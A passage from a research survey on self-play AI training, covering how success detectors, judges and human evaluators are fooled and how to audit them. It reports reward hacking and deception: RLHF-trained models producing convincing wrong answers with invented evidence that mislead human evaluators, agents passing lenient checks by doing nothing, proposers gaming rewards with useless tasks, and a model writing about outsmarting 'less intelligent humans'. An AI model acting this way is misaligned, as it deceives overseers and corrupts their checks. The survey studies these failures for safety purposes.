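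These results are less alarming than the collapses under majority voting, which may be due to the training method. The labels stayed fixed throughout each round, the model discarded solutions it was unsure about, and there were only a few rounds, so the solver had less opportunity to adapt to the errors in its own verdicts. The integration experiment by Simonds and colleagues also showed that a solver can learn real skills from an imperfect judge. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which looks for conditions under which majority votes can replace verified answers, calls it an open question when training without labels works. It also cites evidence that some reported gains come from meaningless rewards or from test questions the model had already seen.

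### Human evaluators can be misled too

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judged models' answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model with an automatic reward that imitates human judgements. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs.

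The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training. The false acceptance rates below use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

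| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, model of human verdicts on such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passage questions, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the reward in the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become careless. The flawed rewards were the likely cause, because models trained on actual correctness improved and misled people much less.

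The models were trained with rewards from automatic substitutes for these evaluators, but what they learned also misled people. Incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Wrong answers about passages came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wen and colleagues did not test experts with unlimited time, who might have noticed more of these errors. But a quick human check of a trained solver could have the same weaknesses as the judge it is meant to verify.

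### What fixed tasks leave out

Nearly all of these experiments used a fixed set of tasks, so they test whether detector errors change what the solver learns, but not whether task generation moves toward harder and stranger tasks. The exceptions are R-Zero, which declined over ten rounds, and *SeRL* (2025). Both combine majority-vote rewards with tasks that the model generates. In such systems the tasks and the solver change together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a decline.

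A proposer could make exploitation worse by finding tasks on which the judge is especially lenient. A learnability filter could limit the damage to the solver. Under Wang's 3B judge, the average acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent, so it would have started between the earlier cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.8 and then passed the upper one. The solver would then have stopped practising its mistakes, but the archive would have listed the problems as mastered, and the proposer would have built its next tasks on a skill that the solver did not have. These experiments used fixed tasks, so they cannot measure that effect.

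## Trials of restricting generation to checkable tasks

If a success detector fails on some tasks, a designer can stop the system from setting those tasks. The strictest version allows only checkable tasks, whose outcome can be determined by a program or a stored reference without a model's judgment. With a perfect check, a learnability filter selects for real difficulty, and the solver gains nothing by making its wrong answers more convincing. Such a check is also equally accurate for strong and weak solvers, whereas the coding judges accepted more of the stronger agents' failures.

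A program can check the wrong thing, and many tasks worth learning can't be checked by a program. The systems below differ mainly in how much of each task they still let the model write.

### Absolute Zero runs the task to get the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to invent and to solve small Python puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the program's output. In a deduction task, the solver is given the program and the input and has to predict the output.

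In an invented example, the proposer reads a few earlier puzzles and is told to write something different. It writes a program that adds up a list of numbers one at a time and returns the first running total above a limit. It picks the list 4, 7, 2 and a limit of 10 as the input, but doesn't supply an answer. The system runs the program and stores the result, 11. The solver has to work out the result by reasoning, and Python compares its answer with 11.

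A proposed puzzle must pass three checks before the solver sees it. The program has to run without an error and return something. It can't use certain packages that might damage the system it runs on. It also has to be deterministic, so the system runs it twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computing time, but this makes the test weak. A program that returns a different value one time in ten would pass 82 percent of the time.

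The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets a puzzle right once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875. As with the bug-planting proposers, the proposer can earn this reward with useless tasks even when the checking is accurate. For example, a program could put its input through pages of arithmetic and return the remainder after dividing the result by four. A solver that guesses would be right a quarter of the time, so the proposer would earn 0.75.

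Absolute Zero has two other kinds of task. In abduction, the solver gets a program and its output and has to find an input that produces that output. Any such input is accepted, because the system checks the answer by running the program on it. In induction, the solver has to write the program from a short description and half of a set of input-output examples. The system then tests the program on the other half, which the solver hasn't seen.

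Induction brings back some of the ambiguity that checking by execution was meant to remove. Infinitely many programs fit a few examples, so the description has to identify the one the proposer meant, but the system doesn't constrain the description. Suppose the program squares a number, the visible examples turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4, and the description is only "transforms a number". A solver's program that doubles the number fits both visible examples, but the check correctly rejects it because the hidden example turns 3 into 9.

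### What the puzzles taught

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table compares two 7-billion-parameter models, before and after training, with two models trained on problems people had selected.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, before | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding model, after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
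| General model, before | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model, after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Trained on 57,000 mathematics problems (ORZ) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Trained on 12,000 coding problems (CodeR1) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

In 2025 the average of 50.4 was the best among comparable models of this size. Much larger models have since surpassed it, but the comparison still shows that a system can learn useful skills from tasks it sets itself when running code provides the answers. The approach also had a drawback in mathematics, where ORZ did better than either Absolute Zero model.

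The rise in mathematics is surprising because none of the training tasks were ordinary mathematics problems. Models trained on coding problems that people had selected gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Some of Absolute Zero's gain may have come from bringing out ability the model already had. An instruction-tuned version of the general model, trained without Absolute Zero, already scored 37.0. Gains also depended on the starting model. A 14-billion-parameter coding model gained 13.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2.

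Training the proposer mattered little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the general model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when the proposer was not shown earlier puzzles. Variety seems to have helped more than learning which puzzles the solver found hard, which resembles the earlier result for bug-planting.

A correct answer also doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is acceptable. The trained Llama model sometimes wrote disturbing passages while solving puzzles, including one about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a system still needs oversight.

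### Checks that come with their own tests

Few tasks for a software agent are puzzles with an output to predict. If a customer wants to exchange a water bottle, for example, someone has to write a program that checks whether the exchange took place. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) has the proposer write this program, along with material to test it, in a format called Code-as-Task.

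The proposer first explores the available tools, for example by looking up customers and orders in a shop's database. It then writes an instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases. In the example the researchers gave the proposer, a customer wants to exchange one item and cancel another order. The verification function looks up both orders in the database. In the failure cases, the exchange uses the wrong replacement item or the wrong payment method.

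Each part allows an automatic test that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The survival rates below are for tasks that Llama-3.1-8B generated for the shop.

| What the proposer must write | Automatic test | What the test is meant to remove | Tasks that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and verification function | The function runs | Broken code | 47.7% |
| Also an example solution | The solution passes | Impossible tasks | 9.5% |
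| Also three failure cases | All three fail | Checks that accept too much | 5.2% |

To see what the tests missed, one researcher read 50 attempts at surviving tasks for each version of the format. Requiring an example solution greatly reduced impossible tasks, such as returning an order that didn't exist, but increased false acceptances. Some verification functions were so lenient that an agent could pass them by doing nothing, and these functions also accept any example solution, right or wrong.

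A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed tasks have checks that accept everything, and the other 90 have strict checks. If the model solves a fifth of the strict tasks, 18 of them pass the filter, along with all 10 lenient ones. The lenient share rises from 10 to 36 percent. The filter therefore favours the tasks with the worst checks, as expected from the formal argument, even though the designer added it to improve quality.

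Adding the failure cases fixed this. The researcher then found no false acceptances in the 50 attempts, though a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 6 percent. The same model also wrote both the three cases and the check, so both may omit the same mistake.

Many invalid tasks remained, usually because the instruction was incomplete. For example, one request was to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. The example solution returns a particular order and passes, and the failure cases return the wrong thing and fail. All the code works, but the solver cannot know which order the customer means. Zhou and colleagues count such cases as false negatives and leave them as an open problem, because finding them requires comparing the meaning of the instruction with the code.

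### Gains from tested checks, and their price

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own successful attempts at 800 surviving tasks, then tested it on existing benchmarks. They compared this approach with an earlier method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, in which the same model writes only an instruction and later judges the attempt.

| Environment | Before training | Model judges itself | Code-as-Task |
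|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Online shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

Web browsing accounts for more than half of the average gain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the Code-as-Task proposer explored the environment before writing tasks and the other proposer did not. In another of the paper's experiments, the model learned from a stronger model's attempts, and training used every attempt regardless of the verdict. Code-as-Task led by only 2.1 points in that experiment, compared with 10.6 when training relied on the verdicts. Better checks probably explain much of the difference between these leads, although vague tasks may also do less harm when a stronger model demonstrates how to handle them.

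Only 5.2 percent of proposed tasks survive the filtering, so getting 800 would take roughly 15,000 proposals. A smaller set would not have worked as well, because further training on just 200 tasks slightly lowered scores on the calculation benchmark. Training on 800 calculation tasks that the researchers had inspected by hand worked better than training on the model's own tasks, so the flaws that survived filtering still hurt performance.

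Checks written by people can also be too lenient. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent could pass 40 percent of the airline benchmark's tasks by taking no action, and removed those tasks. Some may have been requests that the agent should refuse, but a check based only on the final database can't distinguish a justified refusal from a failure to act. OMNI-EPIC's generated checks have the same problem, such as the one that accepts any contact with a wall.

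### Answers taken from web pages

Another way to avoid relying on a model's opinion is to take the answer from outside material. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that audited R-Zero, uses the open web. A user names a field, such as mathematics, and the model divides it into narrower topics, such as calculus, then differential equations, then one method for solving them. The system searches for pages on the narrowest topic and cleans them up. The proposer reads a page and writes questions with reference answers, which the solver answers without seeing the page.

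Hiding the page from the solver prevents it from copying the answer. Storing a reference answer also prevents the kind of collapse seen under majority voting. A rule-based filter removes malformed questions and answers that a program couldn't compare. But the proposer still has to interpret the page, judge whether the question makes sense without it and choose which answer to store. If the page is wrong or the proposer misreads it, the program compares the solver's answers with a false one.

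The reward for moderate difficulty should remove many questions whose stored answer is wrong, because every correct attempt at them fails and they look impossible. Under WIST's formula, the proposer's reward for a question is about 0.04 if no attempt matches the stored answer and 1 if half of them do. This protection fails if the solver often makes the same mistake that produced the stored answer, which is plausible because one model both proposes and solves the questions.

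WIST raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 33.3 to 43.1. R-Zero, which uses no outside material, reached 40.6, and SPICE, which writes questions from a fixed collection of curated documents, reached 41.8. WIST also scored highest with three larger models, but SPICE scored slightly higher with a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this partly to noise on the open web, which a small model may handle badly.

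These results don't show whether outside material prevents a long decline. R-Zero ran for only three rounds here, so the comparison probably measured it near its best, before the decline seen in the earlier ten-round results. WIST ran for 50 training steps.

The researchers also applied WIST to medicine, where it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on three exams from 40.2 to 55.0 percent. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.8 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reliable checks are hard to design in medicine and law, where a question may be ambiguous or have several acceptable answers. Exams that mark a single option as correct can't measure how well the training handled such questions.

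### Answers at the end of a chain of facts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, trained agents that search for information over several steps. They took answers from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. One example path runs from Einstein through ETH Zurich, Zurich and Switzerland to Bern. The proposer has to write a question whose answer is the last item on the path.

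They built on an earlier system, Search Self-Play, whose proposer received only the answer and had to devise a question on its own. At first, 8.3 percent of its questions were well formed and answerable. Giving the proposer a path raised this share early in training, because the path supplied real connections to ask about.

Every link in a question's path is recorded in the database, but the question may still have more than one answer. For example, "Which city is in the country of Einstein's university?" has several correct answers, including Zurich and Geneva. The system therefore also has a language model try to answer each question from retrieved documents, and keeps the question only if the model's answer matches the expected one. The method reduces the role of a model's judgment but does not remove it, because a model also chose the paths.

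The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate even when the solver never succeeds, so an invalid question that passes the check can earn the maximum reward. This system therefore depends more on its check than WIST or Absolute Zero does.

The paths also limit what the system can ask. Each has three to seven links, which caps the number of facts a question can connect, though confusing side branches can make the question harder. Wu and colleagues extracted 50,000 sets of paths before training began, using 973 types of relation, so the collection of trivia is broad but fixed.

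In the test that isolates the effect of the paths, adding them to Search Self-Play raised Qwen3-8B's average on seven question-answering benchmarks only from 54.9 to 55.2. But the choice of checkable task affected what the solver became good at. Scores rose on benchmarks whose questions require several facts, for example from 57.4 to 59.3 on HotpotQA, and fell on benchmarks whose questions require one, for example from 58.2 to 55.8 on PopQA.

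Giving the solver partial credit when its answer was wrong but its reasoning mentioned items on the path raised the average further, to 56.1. A program can check for these mentions by matching text, but a solver can mention Zurich without making progress toward Bern. The correlation between mentions and correct answers was weak, rising to 0.16. Wu and colleagues limited the risk by giving at most 0.3 points for mentions and full reward for any correct answer, whatever route the solver took.

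### Robot tasks chosen to suit the detector

In robotics, the limits of checking can determine which tasks researchers study. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, wanted a robot to practise by itself and learn from its successful attempts. They were interested in folding laundry, but the range of clothes and starting positions made that impractical, so they narrowed the task to folding one sock.

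Scripted rules about the sock's shape and area weren't a reliable way to detect whether it was folded in half. The researchers then trained a classifier on 200 human demonstrations and 700 labelled robot attempts, but it still misjudged 10 to 20 percent of attempts it hadn't been trained on. Some cases were hard even for people to label. The researchers switched to a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more grip, but the robot sometimes folded the sock twice into a Z shape, which was hard to see without depth information.

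The researchers therefore changed the task to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, which a simple colour rule could detect. This solved the detection problem, but the mitt seemed to deform during hundreds of attempts and the robot's success rate fell, so they switched to rigid objects. They conclude that autonomous practice is realistically limited to tasks such as picking up, placing or inserting rigid objects, and that resetting the task reliably matters as well as detecting success.

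Mirchandani and colleagues made these choices themselves, but an automatic filter for checkable tasks would make them without recording them. A proposer that started with laundry would end up with tasks involving hooks and pegs, and its archive would not show that laundry was the original goal. Better vision models may have made more tasks checkable since 2024, but in the recent tests on robot recordings, success was still hard to judge when it depended on contact.

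A less strict approach lets the proposer learn from experience what to avoid. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a team of language-model agents sets practice tasks for a robot, writes code to attempt them and saves successful code as reusable skills. The proposer reads lessons from earlier failures, such as a missing precondition. The system then multiplies two scores for each proposed task and picks the task with the highest result. One score favors rarely tried combinations of objects and skills, and the other peaks when the required skills have succeeded about half the time.

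The practice helped. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the system succeeded 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.2 percent for a simpler coding agent that had not practised. Part of this gain may come from using a team of agents rather than from practice. In a clearer test, giving the saved skills to the simpler agent raised its success rate by 8.9 percentage points in another simulator.

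However, a memory of the robot's failures doesn't show which tasks the detector can't judge. Model agents decide whether each practice task succeeded, so if they judge a failed task too leniently, it is recorded as a success. The system partly guards against this by tracking how well each saved skill works in later tasks and hiding skills that keep failing. A false success can be discovered when the robot tries to use the skill again, if the later verdict is more accurate than the original one.

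### How much open-endedness the limits give up

One objection is that confining a system to checkable tasks destroys the open-endedness that the restriction was meant to protect. Zhao and colleagues answer that code is an open-ended medium. Programming languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation, so a proposer that writes programs will never run out of new tasks.

This answers only part of the objection, because an infinite set of tasks can still leave out most of what someone wants. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random output and those that use certain packages, and its solver never has to ask a customer to clarify a request. It could generate tasks forever without producing one that requires judging whether a story is entertaining. Zhao and colleagues hope to add programs with random output and other sources of feedback, including the web, simulators and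 the real world. Those sources would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as success.

A system may cover only a small part of even the tasks it is allowed to generate. When WIST divided mathematics into two levels, it found only about 40 topics, and it needed deeper levels to find more. It also accepts a new intermediate topic only if the name closely matches a Wikipedia title, which excludes invented concepts but would also exclude a topic too new to have an article. Zhou and colleagues compared the lengths of example solutions before and after filtering, and found that filtering narrowed the spread for Llama-3.1-8B's tasks but hardly changed it for the 70-billion-parameter version's. The loss of variety may therefore shrink as proposers improve, although solution length is a crude measure of variety.

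Whether narrow practice teaches broad skills matters more than the size of the task space, and the evidence on this is mixed. Training on Absolute Zero's code puzzles improved performance in mathematics, and training on WIST's mathematics questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 51.5 to 55.7 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. By contrast, Code-as-Task mostly taught habits specific to each environment, such as asking for a customer's email address before looking up an account. One model trained on all four environments averaged 23.0 percent, slightly below the 23.5 percent average for separately trained models.

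Most of these tests of transfer are themselves checkable tasks, scored against a stored answer or a database. They can show that practice on one kind of checkable task helps with another, but not whether it helps with tasks that no program can mark. The restriction seems worthwhile for reasoning in code and mathematics, because it makes judgments of success reliable and the skills carry over. If a robot is meant to fold laundry, though, the restriction may exclude that task.

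## Trials of improving the detector as tasks change

A designer could leave the proposer free to set any task and try to keep the detector accurate as the tasks change. Some researchers train the detector alongside the solver, while others give the detector information that the solver lacks or let it consult a stronger one.

### Three models trained in turn

*J-Zero*, from August 2026, trains a proposer (which it calls the challenger), a solver and a judge in turn. The proposer and solver start as copies of one small language model. The judge is a reward model that gives each answer a score instead of a pass or fail. It was already trained on a large set of preference data, so the "zero data" in the paper's title refers to the tasks. Most of the tasks, such as planning a family trip to Paris, have no single right answer.

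In each round, the proposer sets tasks and earns a higher reward for those on which the judge gives the solver's answers low scores. The system then keeps the tasks whose answers vary most in score, and the solver trains to raise its scores on them. A task can therefore look hard because the judge underrates good answers, or worth practising because the judge scores erratically.

The researchers train the judge last, on pairs of answers to the same task. Training it on its own scores could reinforce its biases, so they instead assume which answer is better based on how the models produced each one. In a role pair, they assume the solver's answer is better than the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer tasks. In a subtask pair, the proposer splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The researchers assume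 this combined answer is better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

The table shows average scores for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained on role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Judge trained on subtask pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

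Training the judge helped, but the system made about 70 percent of the total gain with a frozen judge. The two versions improved together for three rounds, then the frozen version levelled off while the full system kept improving through round ten.

### What a 60 percent win rate establishes

To check the assumed orderings, the researchers had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge each pair from every round in both orders, and they discarded ties. For role pairs, the model preferred the solver's answer in more than 60 percent of comparisons in every round, but the share fell from 87.9 percent to about 66 percent.

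The other assumption was much less accurate at first. Claude preferred the combined answer in only 21.1 percent of subtask pairs in the first round, and in fewer than half until the fourth, probably because the solver could not yet answer the subtasks reliably. Later the share reached 70 to 80 percent. The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 54.5 percent of its first-round labels matched Claude's preferences, slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

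The researchers attribute the decline in role pairs to harder tasks rather than to unreliable labels. As tasks approach the solver's limits, both models answer poorly and the gap in quality narrows. That cause is plausible, but if the solver's answer is better only two times in three, a third of the labels are still wrong.

A win rate above 60 percent shows that, by Claude's assessment, the assumption holds more often than not. It doesn't measure how often the trained judge is right, because Claude assessed the training pairs and not the judge's scores. It also doesn't show that the preferred answer was good enough to count as a success, which is what a success detector has to decide. One of two travel plans would still win if both included a museum that is closed that day.

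The wrong labels are also systematic, because every role pair favours the solver. A judge could therefore fit all of these pairs by learning to recognise the solver's style, while a judge that always picked the better answer would fit only about 66 percent. The subtask pairs limit this shortcut, because in them the proposer writes the preferred answer and the solver writes the rejected one.

The researchers also tested the judge itself on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs unrelated to the training tasks. Its accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent over the ten rounds. On "hard" pairs, in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, it rose from 85.08 to 89.85 percent, while on "easy" pairs it fell from 97.40 to 96.66 percent. This is good evidence that training made the judge less likely to favor an answer for its polish, but weak evidence of how well it judges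 tasks that are hard to do.

### A source document that the solver can't see

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, May 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge and gives it information that the solver lacks. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, such as a long question or a request for a plan. The judge reads the same article and writes a list of criteria. The solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. Its score is the share of the criteria that its answer meets.

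In an invented example, the article describes a flood, and the task is to explain why the town's defences failed. One criterion might be that the answer names the pumping station that lost power. Many different answers could meet this criterion, so the judge can look for several such facts instead of a single correct answer.

The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's average score on a task is 0.5, and the solver trains only on tasks where its average is between 0.2 and 0.8. After three rounds, the three models' average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks had risen from 24.4 to 34.8, from 30.7 to 38.5 and from 37.7 to 43.1. Their scores also rose by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, which have known answers, so the solvers had really learned something.

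The frozen judge still needed safeguards. Kwan and colleagues had it reject tasks that ignored the article or left unclear what they referred to, and they penalised long answers. Without the task checks, the third model's average fell to 37.4 in round three, because the proposer drifted toward generic tasks on which the solver still got middling scores. Without the length penalty, it fell to 32.8. Both versions had scored about as well as the full system through round two, so a shorter trial would not have revealed the problem.

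The size of the model mattered more for writing the criteria than for applying them. Varying the model that marked the answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead of the usual 8-billion one to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points. The smaller model often left out specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could pass. OMNI-EPIC's program that accepted any contact with a wall had a similar fault.

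The paper's main text doesn't compare the judge's marks with human marks as the tasks get harder. The solver's average score stayed near 0.5 during training (0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 in the three rounds), but the judge awarded those scores, and a judge that became more lenient as the tasks got harder could produce the same numbers. Stronger evidence comes from a longer run, in which the third model's benchmark average kept rising through round six, to 44.8. The frozen judge in *J-Zero* stopped being useful much sooner, perhaps because it had no document to refer to.

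### Hints instead of verdicts

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) removed the judge. The proposer writes a request and a short hint, and the solver answers once without the hint and once with it. Training then teaches the solver to prefer the hinted answer, so that it eventually writes such answers without a hint.

The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's opinion of its first answer. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the measure is

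δ = (1/T) × Σ [ln P(token without the hint) − ln P(token with the hint)],

where P is the probability that the solver gives to each token after the ones before it. If the hint makes no difference, δ is zero. Requests for advice, the largest group in the first round's training pairs, had an average δ of 0.045, so the hint made each token of the first answer about 4 percent less likely.

A large δ shows that the hint affected the solver's reply, but a bad hint can produce as large a δ as a good one. Suppose the solver is asked the earlier question about the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, and correctly replies that the question doesn't give enough information. The hint "all four sides are equal" would make that reply much less likely and produce a high δ, so training would favour the wrong answer, 25.

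Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible solver if the proposer explores widely enough and the hinted answer is nearly always the better one. The second condition needs checking, but the paper's main text reports no independent count of how often it holds. A similar assumption in *J-Zero*, about combined answers, was at first wrong in almost four of five comparisons.

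To reduce bad pairs, the system trains only on those in the lower half of the δ range, partly because hints with a high δ may give away the answer. After one round, the average benchmark score was slightly higher with this filter (34.96) than without it (34.65). The score before training was 33.95.

Two rounds raised the average scores of two 8-billion-parameter models by 1.5 and 1.1 points. The δ values also rose from the first round to the second. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer was finding harder weaknesses in a stronger solver, but δ would also have risen if the hints had misled the solver more or given away more of the answer.

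### Does the judge learn the solver's mistakes?

Training a judge inside the loop could make it adopt the solver's errors. In *J-Zero*, the solver learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, and the role pairs then train the judge to prefer the solver's answers. If the solver finds a phrase that earns undeserved marks, it will use the phrase in more of its answers, and the judge will learn to prefer those answers. Subtask pairs offer only partial protection, because the phrase may remain in the combined answer too.

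The independent checks suggest that the judge did not learn to reward tricks on a large scale. The solver's scores on checkable benchmarks rose over ten rounds, which would be unlikely if the judge had mainly done so. The improvement on plainly written answers in RM-Bench is also evidence against one common kind of trick. R-Quest's validity gate also worked better with continued training than when frozen.

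But each check could miss an error shared by the judge and solver. Other models wrote the answers in RM-Bench, so they wouldn't include a trick that only this solver uses. Claude and the models that scored the open-ended benchmarks might make the same mistakes as the judge, as judges from other model families did in Zhou's experiment.

Freezing the judge prevents it from learning the solver's mistakes, but the solver can still learn the judge's weaknesses, as the length penalty in SCOPE shows. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a drift toward overrated outputs when no program or answer key checks the work, but it also cites a fixed judge that stayed accurate when judging the solver trained against it.

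Zhou reduced false acceptance from 72 percent to 1.2 percent by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the solver's. Training the solver on these stricter verdicts kept false acceptance at zero.

The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems that the solver got wrong, but on a task that neither model can solve, it would commit to a wrong answer and reject correct ones. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it would not work for a marketing plan.

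### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A stronger judge may be able to solve tasks that a weaker one can't. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cheap judge can decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a more capable model. (This is a different group from those behind R-Quest and WIST.) The cheap judge, JEV, is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, that verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment, decides the case without seeing JEV's verdict.

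Each test item in the table is a pair of answers, and the judge has to choose the better one.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 when unsure | GPT-6 alone | Passed to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 ordinary preferences | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% |
| 270 difficult questions (JudgeBench) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% |
| 570 difficult questions, new sets | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% |

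On the difficult questions, the combination matched or came close to GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to send most of the pairs to GPT-6. It saved a third of GPT-6's cost on JudgeBench and a quarter on the new sets, compared with nearly three-quarters on ordinary preferences.

Passing a judge's least confident verdicts to a stronger judge works only if the first judge is less confident when it is wrong. JEV made about 50 errors on the 270 JudgeBench pairs, and the 65 percent of pairs that it passed on contained about 45 of them. A random 65 percent would have contained about 33, leaving about 17 errors unchecked instead of 5. The stronger judge must also get those cases right. When JEV judged all 350 JudgeBench pairs, with each pair shown in only one order, it made 75 errors. GPT-6 judged 60 of those pairs correctly and made the same error as JEV on the other 15.

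Neither condition held when Li and colleagues asked judges to find false statements in general prose without a reference. JEV agreed with human labels on only 53.5 percent of the texts, with an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors (AUC 0.498). GPT-5.4, which they used as the stronger model, agreed with the labels on 56.0 percent and was even more confident. A system that set itself many such tasks would gain little by passing them to the stronger model.

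The weaker judge's confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. Li and colleagues did not train a solver, but in training, a solver would be rewarded for producing more of the wrong answers that the weaker judge confidently accepts, because those answers never reach the stronger judge.

The right threshold also changes with the tasks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, JEV could decide every ordinary preference alone but had to hand off 90 percent of the JudgeBench pairs. Li and colleagues recommend using about 100 labelled examples from the task to choose a threshold that looks safe even on a pessimistic estimate. In simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5 percent. An open-ended system would need new labels whenever it moved to a new kind of task.

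### How many verdicts people need to check

People can check only a sample of attempts. To find out whether the detector gets worse as the system advances, they should sample both early and late generations. They should also separate tasks that closely resemble earlier ones from tasks that don't, for example by the novelty filter's measure of distance. A false acceptance rate that rises even on familiar tasks is likely caused by a change in the solver, while a rate that is high on unfamiliar tasks from the start is probably caused by the tasks themselves.

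Suppose the false acceptance rate is 10 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. The standard approximation for the number of failed attempts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. People have to check attempts to find out which ones failed, so if half of them did, they must check about 392 in each group. The same formula gives the numbers for increases of other sizes.

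| False acceptance rises from 10% to | Failed attempts per group | Attempts to check per group, if half failed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 682 | 1,364 |
| 20% | 196 | 392 |
| 30% | 59 | 118 |
| 40% | 29 | 58 |

A small audit can therefore detect a collapse in the detector's performance but will probably miss a gradual decline. An audit that compares early with late tasks, and familiar with unfamiliar tasks within each period, has four groups and needs about 1,570 checks. People spent about 800 hours labelling the 1,019 computer-use runs in OSReward, and at that rate 1,570 checks would take over 1,200 hours. Short video clips or arithmetic answers would take far less time to check.

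The sample must include attempts that the detector rejected. Checking only recorded successes takes less work, but it can't show whether the detector has become worse or the tasks have become harder.

Each attempt should also come from a different task, because repeated attempts at one task may only expose the same fault in its success check. Some runs include too few tasks for such an audit. The OMNI-EPIC run described earlier attempted only 22, so researchers would have to combine many runs.

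Mistakes by the reviewers increase the required sample further. Suppose half of the attempts succeed, the detector accepts 90 percent of those, and reviewers wrongly mark one success in ten as a failure. A rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of failures the detector accepts then looks like a rise from 17 to 26 percent, and detecting it takes about 320 apparent failures per group instead of 196. A second reviewer for doubtful cases might cost less than the extra sample.

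The human labels used in an audit must also stay out of training. Zhou measured the judge's errors with stored answers withheld from both the judge and the solver, so the solver could not learn to satisfy the check. If the designer uses the human labels to retrain the judge or choose a threshold, the next audit needs new labels.
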